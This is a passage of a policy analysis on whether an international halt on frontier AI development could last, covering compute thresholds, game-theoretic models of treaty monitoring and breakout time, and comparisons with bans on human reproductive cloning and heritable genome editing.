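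A halt may therefore need a change of leadership before it can start. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from another. Supporters of a halt can reasonably reply to the arithmetic above that a new leader may favour the halt more than the last one did. New leaders have repaired agreements as well as broken them. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement with one signature. Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted in 1989 that a radar station begun under Brezhnev violated the ABM Treaty, and agreed to dismantle it.

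The reply is right about starting a halt but less convincing about keeping one. A halt could begin only if Washington and Beijing both wanted it at the same time, but either could end it alone. If each had a leader who favoured a halt half the time, independently of the other, both would favour it only a quarter of the time. A halt could be in force more than a quarter of the time only if some leaders kept an agreement they would never have signed, as Reagan did with the ABM Treaty.

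## The growing reward for breaking the agreement

A leader who inherited a halt in its fifteenth year would be more tempted to break it than the leader who signed it. By then a secret project would probably need less money and fewer chips, and its rivals would not have advanced since the halt began. Lobbying, public impatience and elections threaten a halt by changing what people want, but this temptation could grow even if nobody changed their mind.

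### How fast the compute limits would go out of date

Better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for a given capability faster or more slowly than the threefold a year that Scher and colleagues cite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the reduction at roughly two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold, based on comparing models' estimated capabilities with their training compute and release dates, but its range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI cites estimates between threefold and sixtyfold.

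The table shows how such rates would affect two limits in the MIRI draft: the 10^22 FLOP threshold above which training runs need approval, and the cap of 16 H100 chips on an unmonitored cluster. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated maximum, a 16-chip cluster can do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until a system that needed 10^24 FLOP needs only 10^22 | Years until 16 H100s could train, in one year, a system that needed 10^26 FLOP |
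|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| Threefold | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 | 1.5 |

A system that needs 10^24 FLOP today is weaker than chatbots people already use, so unapproved copies of it would do little harm. The last column is more worrying because 10^26 FLOP is close to the scale of the largest training runs so far. At a threefold rate, a small company could secretly build something like a current frontier model less than six years into a halt. After another 4.2 years, it could build a system that now needs 10^28 FLOP.

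These rates may be too high for a world under a halt. Researchers measured them while developers were increasing the compute in their largest training runs about fivefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two changes account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older kind of neural network with the transformer, and found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both changes help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If most progress depends on large training runs in this way, it would slow once nobody could train larger models, and the 1.5-fold row might be the best guide.

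### Why the MIRI draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well as compute. If AI kept needing less compute, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor those. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump during a halt might give inspectors little warning. Finally, somebody might find an approach other than deep learning that needs so little compute that limits on compute would hardly matter.

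Inspectors would help enforce the research ban by checking that approved training runs use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had been doing forbidden research. If the technology advanced anyway, the treaty's technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the permitted cluster size or the list of banned research. MIRI explains that the emergency change would apply for 30 days unless the Executive Council objected.

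Emergency changes would nearly always make the rules stricter. At a threefold annual rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after a year to give the same protection, and after two and a half years even a single chip would be too many. Inspectors who began with a few hundred data centres would end up visiting universities and small businesses, which could reasonably ask why the rules kept tightening when nothing had gone wrong.

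Verification research has also focused on the easier part of the problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards for future work.

A research ban could fail for reasons unrelated to chips. *The Closing Window* points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. A ban aimed at human researchers would also do little once AI systems could do the research. A halt would leave existing systems in use, so its chances of lasting would depend partly on how good those systems were at AI research when it began.

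### The enforcement-cost argument

Critics have argued since the first calls for a pause in 2023 that cheaper hardware would eventually defeat any ban not enforced by intrusive global surveillance. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips ten times as expensive, the same rate of decline would cancel the increase in seven to ten years.

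The human brain gives a rough idea of how far the computation needed to train advanced AI could fall. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match what a brain does, given the right software. Thirty years at that speed comes to about 10^24 operations, the same as the MIRI draft's upper limit for a training run. Stopping improvements in algorithms would be harder still, because they can come from small experiments and spread as text, so a government would have to monitor what researchers write to one another. The critics also point to tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate even though a country gains far less from being one than it might from advanced AI.

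Falling hardware prices and better algorithms would compound. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million at the start of a halt would cost about $1 million after three years and four months. After six years and eight months, it would cost about $10,000.

The argument is weakest on hardware. Prices have fallen because companies invested heavily in better chips, and they would invest less if a halt removed many of their best customers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so governments could also slow hardware progress by limiting chip production. The comparison with the brain shows that cheap human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that anyone is close to knowing how to build it. Tax havens don't threaten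 the lives of people in other countries, so governments have had less reason to act against them than they would have to act against a forbidden AI project.

The argument is much stronger for algorithms, at least if the halt lasts several decades. Governments would have to choose between watching researchers ever more closely and accepting that the limits protected them less each year. The inspections that MIRI proposes might be enough for a ten-year halt, especially if progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year.

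### Changes that governments could not reverse

*The Closing Window* sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett counts some of the political ones among the easiest, because a government that gives in to AI companies or turns inspectors away can change its policy later. He thinks it would be difficult to end a society's dependence on AI or to recover chips that had spread to many owners, and almost impossible to undo a discovery about algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model.

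A model is hard to get rid of because it is easy to copy. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training also produces many copies of a model on different chips, so a developer that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival government that it had. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but they need only a few to run one.

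If the United States left a halt for four years, trained a model that could automate AI research and then rejoined, the other members would have to monitor how people ran models as well as how they trained them. Otherwise, someone with a small cluster could use the new model to help develop a more dangerous one. The halt would then start to affect people's everyday use of AI, which the MIRI draft is meant to avoid.

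Governments may also not notice when they are about to lose control. Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how capable a model will be until someone trains it, so he recommends acting early. His advice is mainly for governments that have not yet agreed to a halt, but members of an existing halt would find it just as hard to judge how much cheating they could tolerate.

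### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a defector would need to get from what an agreement permits to something decisive. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. An AI halt could have a similar target, but breakout time is harder to estimate for AI because a better model can speed up work on its successor, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the other half.

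*Agreements Have a Clock*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this acceleration. In the model, going from an AI that automates the engineering side of machine learning to one that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half only three, so a halt that stopped everyone at the midpoint would leave very little time to respond to a defection. Negotiators who wanted a year's warning would have to stop development early, and they would be wise to aim for more because their estimates could easily be wrong.

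Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty might leave too little time, because it lets countries keep their chips. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version because it preserves the use of existing AI and is easier to accept politically. There is thus some tradeoff between making a halt easy to agree to and making it hard to break.

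An attempt to break out could end a halt even if it failed. MIRI considers a case where a country outside the agreement races to build superintelligence because it thinks it can get there before anyone stops it. The members would probably try to sabotage the project. If they had large stocks of chips and weren't sure the sabotage would work, they might abandon the halt and join the race.

### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

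Gan asks how long two rival countries would keep paying for inspections to verify a halt. One country leads the other by six months. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. They also keep adding chips, each doubling its computing power every six months.

The follower normally gets about 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If it cheats while the leader stands still, it has less to copy as it gets closer and must rely more on its own research. A follower that cheats on the first day of the halt needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. A follower that cheats two years later starts from the same place but has 16 times as many chips. Even though Gan assumes that four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, this follower catches up in less than half the time.

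| Month of the halt when the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

If the leader can restart its own programme immediately, these figures are also how long it has to respond. An official who compared the two countries' best models would see the same gap in month 24 as on the first day, even though the time to respond had fallen by more than half.

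Each country's choice depends on four payoffs. In Gan's example, each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries comply, 20 percent if one cheats and 40 percent if both race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

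| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1.0 each instead of 2.5.

Monitoring can change that if it meets two conditions, the first of which is that it deters cheating. Suppose inspectors would detect an active secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. Their chance of finding it within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that cheats ends up in a race worth 1.0 if it is caught and gets 3.2 if it isn't, while complying is worth 2.5. Complying is therefore worth at least as much as cheating, on average, if *mw* is at least ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5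 − 1.0)], or 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff by 27*m* in the example, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. The rate *m* can therefore be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. This threshold comes from applying Gan's Proposition 4 to the example. After month 18.9, the follower's catch-up time is less than 6.89 months, and the two countries can no longer sustain the halt voluntarily.

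By month 24, monitoring would still work, but it would cost too much. A country that paid for enough inspections would be left with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. This kind of halt might end in an argument over the inspection budget before any country had cheated.

In the model, monitoring is sufficient if cheating would not benefit a country on average, which is a low standard for preventing a catastrophe. At the start of the halt, inspections just strong enough to deter the follower would have only a 32 percent chance of catching it in time. Even with the most monitoring either country would accept, a breakout would have about a 51 percent chance of success. Holding that chance to 10 percent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring. Supporters of a halt who believe that one breakout could kill everyone would want better odds, so for them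 the example is too optimistic.

### What would move the date

Small changes to the example move the date a long way, as Gan's other calculations show.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the halt can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
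| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Cannot start |

Shared safety research helps by making compliance more valuable. In Gan's illustration, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under the halt from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for inspections, so the halt can hold with a window as short as 5.44 months.

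A halt is harder between equals because neither side has a lead to protect it. The United States and China could become equals under a pact, since the gap between them was probably only about six months in 2025 and a halt could let the laggard catch up.

Cheaper monitoring also helps less than the table suggests if the halt is open-ended. Gan assumes a 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a secret programme would not have time to catch up before the leader resumed work on schedule, so the model no longer applies. With no scheduled restart, the window would keep shrinking, and if the published trend continued, even half-price monitoring would cost too much from around month 36.

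Gan calls these dates conditional limits for the chosen inputs and says that the national payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrations, so the dates don't predict how long a real treaty would last. The model also examines one review of the agreement at a time. Countries that expected to renew a halt repeatedly might cooperate for longer, because each would have more future cooperation to lose. False alarms, which the model leaves out, could make them abandon the halt sooner.

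Two other assumptions matter more for an open-ended halt. The model assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever governments agree, but companies forbidden to train larger models would probably buy fewer chips. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, the danger Gan describes would stop growing too. The model also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would therefore matter only if it were useful in itself, perhaps for cyberattacks or weapons research. In an open-ended halt, the leader would have no scheduled restart, and the follower could keep going as long as nobody detected a reason to end the halt.

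### Whether breaking the agreement would pay

A successful breakout might not be the prize assumed so far. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a government acting purely in its own interest might not want to win, because losing control of a superintelligence would harm the country that built it as much as anyone else.

In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its system, to the ruin of both. A safe win is worth 1, and the cost of losing control can be larger than that. Given that its rival pauses, a state also does better to pause if that cost is at least

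(*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (the rival's chance of winning) − 1.

*W* is the winner's advantage over the loser, on a scale from 0 to 1. *B* measures how much a state improves its odds by racing against a rival that has paused, and it shrinks as people become less certain that superintelligence is possible. The rival's chance of winning is the chance it would have if both states made the same choice.

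Suppose two equally capable enemies think the winner would take everything and are fairly sure that superintelligence can be built, so that *W* is 1 and *B* is 1.5. The formula then gives 1.6, which means each will keep to a pause, as long as the other does too, if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. That seems a low bar for anyone who takes human extinction seriously. For a state to pause while its rival races, however, the ratio would have to be about 8.9.

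Roussel and colleagues call the range between those two values the world of trust. In this range, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Below the lower value, both race. A state that is behind needs more fear to stay in a halt than one that is ahead. If the leader would win an even contest 73 percent of the time, the leader's threshold drops to about 0.4 and the laggard's rises to 2.8.

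Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control. They cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then created. Signing a declaration or creating an institute is much easier than giving up a technological lead, and in late 2026 the American and Chinese governments still showed no interest in a halt. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Even so, its main point holds. Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on what governments believe, and they need not believe that it is.

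### If governments become less afraid

The same dependence on belief makes a halt fragile. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses once, but a real halt would require governments to repeat that choice every year, and their fear could fade along with the public's.

The less a government fears losing control of AI, the less suspicion of cheating it would tolerate before leaving the halt. Among the equally capable enemies described above, a government that rates the harm from losing control at 3 should stay in until it thinks there is a 52 percent chance that its rival is cheating. If it lowers that rating to 2, it should leave at 21 percent. An ambiguous satellite photograph that it could ignore at the higher rating might lead it to resume development at the lower one.

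A government could also come to see losing control as less likely, while still thinking it would be terrible. Suppose its estimate of the risk from racing falls from 15 to 5 percent, and racing would improve its odds of winning as much as before. The penalty needed to keep it in a halt then rises from 1.6 to about 6.8. Progress in safety research could lower the estimate in this way, so a halt might become less stable by giving that research time to succeed. Losing the halt would do no harm if the research had really made AI safe, but it would be dangerous if one government became convinced of this before the evidence justified it.

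Gan's example is just as sensitive. If both governments came to think that a race carried a 30 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 40 percent, with everything else unchanged, the halt could hold only until about month six. At 25 percent, the critical window would be about 13 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so the halt could not begin.

Deterrence can also fail when countries fear a race too much. In Gan's model, it depends on each country's threat to resume development if it catches the other cheating. In the underlying scenario, a race from the start of the halt ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. When Gan uses this much higher risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than carry out its threat. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. Safety research during the halt gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat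 becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the halt can then hold only until month 10.4.

People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone can't credibly threaten to build it. The MIRI draft relies on sanctions and force instead. A small country outside the agreement would have good reason to take those threats seriously, but the United States and China would have less reason to, since each has nuclear weapons and could retaliate.

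## Why bans on human reproductive cloning have lasted

Bans on human reproductive cloning suggest that a ban can last even after it becomes easier to break. Scientists have known how to make cloned human embryos since 2013, and in 2018 a Chinese team used much the same method to produce baby monkeys. Yet nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Stanford law professor Henry Greely finds it even stranger that people no longer announce plans to make one, and he calls this "a real mystery" in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020).

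Reproductive cloning means creating a child with the same nuclear genes as another person. Researchers would remove the nucleus from an egg, fuse the egg with a body cell from the person they wanted to copy, and start it dividing with a jolt of electricity. A doctor would then transfer the embryo to a woman's womb. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists make the embryo the same way but take stem cells from it after five or six days, which destroys it.

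### From Dolly to a failed treaty

News of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, broke on 23 February 1997. Nine days later President Clinton barred all federal agencies from paying for human cloning. In *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, Clinton (1997) explained that the existing limits on embryo research did not explicitly cover embryos made for implantation and did not bind every agency. He could not stop private laboratories by memorandum, so he asked them to observe the ban voluntarily.

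The first binding treaty, the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), followed within a year. It prohibits any attempt to create a person genetically identical to someone else, living or dead. The protocol has no end date, and a party can leave on about three months' notice. The MIRI draft agreement would make leaving much harder, but the cloning protocol has lasted without such barriers because no party appears to have wanted to leave.

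Many European states never joined the Council of Europe's cloning protocol. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, counted ratifications by 23 of the Council's 47 members, and Turkey became the 24th later that year. Britain, Germany and Russia had not signed the parent convention by November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025), so they could not join the protocol. Britain and Germany ban reproductive cloning under their own laws. Germany's ban, in its Embryo Protection Act, dates from 1990, six years before Dolly the sheep was born.

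Several people tried to clone humans before lawmakers could ban it, or said they were trying. Greely recalls Richard Seed, a physicist who announced plans to clone people but seems to have done nothing, and two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, who claimed pregnancies but never a birth. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious group that believes aliens told it to clone humans, said it had produced 14 babies by 2004 but let nobody test them.

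The UN General Assembly began work on a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, at the request of France and Germany. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but the talks broke down over cloning for research. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban both, partly because they thought a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse research cloning. Britain, China and others would not give up research cloning.

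On 8 March 2005, after four years, the UN General Assembly settled for a declaration with no legal force, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It asked governments to outlaw human cloning insofar as it was "incompatible with human dignity" and failed to protect human life, so states could still argue about whether research cloning was included. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, China, India, France and Britain voted against the declaration while repeating that they opposed reproductive cloning. Singapore's delegate complained that states had failed to write a ban on reproductive cloning into a treaty even though they all still opposed it.

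UNESCO tried again from 2008. Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, describes a working group that recommended a treaty, dropped the recommendation the next year and then restored it. In 2015 an expert committee again called for a binding ban, and the governments' committee welcomed the call, but nobody started drafting the ban.

### How many countries ban it, and why the United States doesn't

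No international body seems to keep a current list of national bans. In the early 2000s, fewer than 30 of the UN's 191 members had a ban, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* reports more than 50 bans in 2007. Press reports since 2018 usually put the number at about 70, a little over a third of all countries.

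A count of statutes leaves out some restrictions on human reproductive cloning. *Variations and voids*, a legal survey from the early 2000s, lists India as having no law on cloning but having guidelines that reject reproductive cloning. It also lists Israel, which imposed a five-year moratorium in 1999 instead of a permanent ban. The Israeli parliament later extended it more than once, so at least one temporary ban has lasted beyond its original term.

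The count also doesn't show how much each law covers. Langlois notes that most national laws name the technique used to make Dolly, so they may not cover newer ones. Such a law can go out of date, just as a compute threshold can. Canada's 2004 law avoids the problem by forbidding anyone to create a human clone "by using any technique".

The United States has no federal law against cloning a person, even though nearly everyone in Congress has opposed doing so. The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, a chapter on American cloning policy, explains that Republicans mostly wanted to ban creating any cloned embryo, while Democrats mostly wanted to ban only transferring one to a womb. Opponents called the Democrats' kind of bill "clone-and-kill", because researchers could do nothing with a cloned embryo except freeze or destroy it.

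The US House of Representatives passed a total ban on human cloning in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204. Supporters of each kind of ban preferred no law to the other kind.

A mixture of state laws and federal regulation governs human cloning in the United States. When The New Atlantis surveyed the states, seven banned all human cloning, ten banned only the reproductive kind, and more than half had no law on the subject. Oregon, where scientists first cloned human embryos successfully, was among those without one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote in 1998 that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. According to The New Atlantis, the letter led to no further action, but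 Greely reports that the FDA stopped Clonaid's work at a laboratory in West Virginia.

No worldwide treaty bans human reproductive cloning, no inspectors check for it, and it remains legal in many countries. Supporters of an AI halt can cite cloning as evidence that restraint can last, but it provides little evidence about whether a treaty could restrain countries that wanted to break it.

### Letting the research continue

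The distinction between reproductive and research cloning, which ruined the UN talks, made bans easier to keep in some countries. In 2001 Britain allowed licensed research on cloned embryos. That November a court ruled that the country's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, and within weeks Parliament made it a crime to place one in a woman. Australia banned both kinds of cloning in 2002, then legalised research cloning under licence in 2006 and kept the reproductive ban. Supporters of relaxation conditions hope an AI halt could be loosened in roughly the same way, with part of it lifted and the rest kept.

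Scientists who could continue their research had little reason to fight the reproductive ban, and many campaigned for it. Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* reports that 63 national science academies asked the UN to prohibit reproductive cloning and leave research cloning legal. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes reproductive cloning, lists 40 Nobel laureates, several medical associations and the US National Academy of Sciences on the same side. The Academy wanted a ban with substantial penalties.

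Research cloning then lost much of its appeal. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into something like embryonic stem cells, and he and an American team did the same with human cells a year later. Greely points out that this method is far simpler and needs no eggs or embryos. If it had arrived in 2001, the UN might have got its treaty, though states that had defended the research for years might have kept defending it out of habit.

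An AI halt could use the same approach by leaving existing models and narrow systems legal, as the MIRI draft does. But the boundary is much clearer for cloning, because it depends on whether an embryo is placed in a womb, which research laboratories have no need to do. Training permitted AI systems requires many of the same chips and skills as training forbidden ones.

### Five explanations

Low demand is the simplest explanation. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge says that nobody has suggested a good reason to clone a person. A clone of a dead child would be a different child, with different experiences. Greely doubts that the public understands this, and observes that bereaved parents, ambitious young scientists and egocentric billionaires still exist. Low demand explains why no cloning industry exists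 to lobby for legalisation. But an attempt would need only one rich eccentric, and low demand doesn't explain why none seems to have tried.

Better fertility treatment removes most of the medical demand for cloning. Doctors can inject a single sperm into an egg, and couples who can't produce usable sperm or eggs can get them from donors. Cloning would still appeal to people who wanted a genetic child and couldn't have one otherwise. Researchers can already make mouse eggs and sperm from skin cells, and if they learn to do the same for humans, that demand will mostly disappear too. This explanation is the most likely of the five to grow stronger with time.

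Moral revulsion at human cloning has lasted so far. When Gallup asked Americans in 2001 whether cloning humans was morally acceptable, 7 percent said it was, and the share has stayed below 20 percent since. Greely notes that companies now clone pets and livestock and that a champion polo team rides cloned ponies, so people can get used to cloned animals without accepting cloned humans. But the revulsion may depend on nobody having met a human clone. Many people found "test-tube babies" disturbing until healthy ones were born. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* reports that advocates of reproductive cloning expected opposition to weaken in a similar way once a cloned child was presented to the world.

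Cloning also gives a country no military or economic advantage. A clone of a country's best soldier, for example, would take about eighteen years to grow up and would still need training. A country that bans cloning therefore loses nothing if its neighbour allows it, which is why bans have lasted even though some countries don't have one.

According to Langlois, the danger to mother and child is the one reason against cloning that both its supporters and opponents mostly accept. In the 2018 monkey experiment, about 80 embryos made from fetal cells led to six pregnancies and two live births, a success rate of 2.5 percent. The team also tried cells from adult monkeys, which copying an adult would require. Those cells led to 22 pregnancies and two live births, and both babies died soon afterwards.

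In January 2024, members of the same group reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. Cloned placentas often develop badly, so the researchers replaced the cells that form the placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo. They made 113 cloned embryos, transferred 11 and got one surviving monkey, which is 0.9 percent of the embryos made or 9 percent of those transferred. The 9 percent rate is the one to compare with 2018, though one birth is too little evidence to establish much of an improvement.

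No responsible doctor would try this on women at such rates. But danger is the explanation most likely to stop applying, because researchers can legally keep improving the method in monkeys. If they made it safe enough, the FDA's refusal would lose its basis, since it rests on unresolved safety questions. The Council of Europe's protocol bans cloning mainly as an offence against human dignity, which better success rates would not change. The case for an AI halt is much closer to the FDA's.

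Cloning bans may have lasted because if one of these five reasons disappears, the others can still sustain them. Suppose any one reason could sustain the bans alone, and each had a 20 percent chance of disappearing within twenty years, independently of the others. The chance of losing all five in that time would be about 0.03 percent. An AI halt, by contrast, would rest mainly on fear of the danger, and any of several pressures could end it.

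The real figure for cloning must be higher, because a healthy cloned child would weaken the arguments from danger and revulsion at the same time and perhaps create demand. Also, probably not every reason could sustain the bans alone.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing is a partial test, because people have also objected to it as dangerous and unnatural, but more people want what it might provide than want cloning. Scientists change the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and any resulting child can pass the change on. Parents might use it to spare their children an inherited disease or, more speculatively, to make them healthier or cleverer. Greely suggested in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* that this prospect had drawn public interest away from cloning.

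In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72 percent of Americans approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. Only 19 percent approved of doing so to make the baby more intelligent, and even that is higher than the share who usually accept human cloning.

Laws against editing are at least as common as laws against cloning. Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) describes a survey of 106 countries, 96 of which had relevant laws, guidelines or treaty commitments. Seventy-five prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. The Council of Europe's parent convention also forbids genetic changes meant to pass to descendants.

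These rules did not stop He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had edited embryos to resist HIV and that twin girls had been born from them. A third child was born in 2019. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Since 2021, implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a specific crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

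Demand only partly explains why the ban on editing embryos was broken and the ban on cloning lasted. He Jiankui seems to have wanted scientific fame at least as much as customers. Editing was also much easier than cloning, since a competent fertility laboratory could inject the editing tool into an ordinary embryo. Both factors matter for AI, which offers fame as well as money and becomes easier to build as methods improve.

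Since December 2015 the US Congress has attached a clause to the FDA's yearly funding that prevents the agency from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, partly because it also blocks a treatment for some inherited diseases, but the full committee put it back. The clause needs renewal every year, but lawmakers usually copy such clauses from one spending bill to the next, and when they can't agree on a new bill they tend to extend the old one, clauses included. This means the clause usually stays in place unless its opponents organise a majority to remove it.

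Investors have nevertheless begun to bet on embryo editing. In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards editing human embryos. Preventive had raised about $30 million, and the Wall Street Journal reported that its backers included OpenAI's Sam Altman and that it had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would first establish whether editing could be safe. Anthropic's share offering raised about 2,700 times as much as Preventive had, so even embryo editing, which is more tempting than cloning, has faced only a tiny fraction of the commercial pressure on AI.

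Three scientific and industry bodies responded in May 2025 by calling for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Unlike most cloning bans, their proposal has an end date, perhaps because many scientists expect editing to become safe enough to use one day. No further births of edited children have come to light since 2019. The restraint has therefore held since He's conviction, but under more strain than the restraint on cloning.

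### The same pressures on cloning and AI

The table compares the two biological bans with an AI halt.

| Pressure | Reproductive cloning | Heritable genome editing | AI halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Small companies clone pets and livestock, but there is no human market | A few start-ups with modest funding | Some of the world's most valuable companies depend on continued progress |
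| Lobbying | Leading scientists campaigned for a ban | Scientific bodies want a moratorium, while start-ups promote the technology | Companies fund both sides of the argument over regulation, but not a halt |
| Public patience | Most people disapprove and give up nothing | Many people approve of preventing disease | Most people are worried but also expect benefits |
| Changes of leadership | American presidents of both parties opposed it | Congress kept its ban under presidents of both parties | Neither Washington nor Beijing supported a halt in late 2026 |
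| Reward for breaking the ban | Small, and not clearly growing | Possibly large for families, but slow for countries | Possibly a decisive lead, and easier to reach each year |

The clearest evidence that bans on reproductive cloning can last is that opposition to the practice has survived changes of leadership. George W. Bush limited federal funding for stem-cell research, and Barack Obama reversed that policy in March 2009. In the same announcement, The New Atlantis reports, Obama called cloning to produce children "dangerous, profoundly wrong". Although his supporters differed from Bush's, he could maintain this opposition because no important group among them wanted cloned children, whereas a president who inherited an AI halt would have plenty of supporters who wanted better AI.

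The last row of the table matters most. Cloning has become more feasible since 1997, but success still brings little except notoriety. In Gan's model of an AI halt, by contrast, extra computing power shortens the time a defector needs to take the lead.

A violation of a cloning ban also does less damage than a violation of an AI halt could. If Clonaid's claim to have cloned 14 children had been true, the children would have needed protection from journalists, but other countries could have kept their bans without inspecting laboratories in the Bahamas. A single violation of an AI halt, even an undetected one, could put everyone in danger, and discovering one could persuade the other parties to resume development. A halt would therefore need almost perfect compliance, which cloning bans have never required.

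### The dispute over the precedent

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, often cites cloning when people tell him that nobody can stop AI. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that biologists had given up a lot of money by deciding not to clone people or edit their descendants' genes, because humanity might lose control of what happened to its species. He also rejected the argument that China would never hold back, saying that its government had jailed the one scientist who cloned a human, and had done so for its own reasons, not to please the West.

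Tegmark was evidently thinking of He Jiankui, who edited embryos and did not clone anyone. The mistake weakens his example, because he uses a violation of the ban on embryo editing as evidence that the ban on cloning is strong. His claim about money is also doubtful for cloning, which had few potential customers, though it is more plausible for editing.

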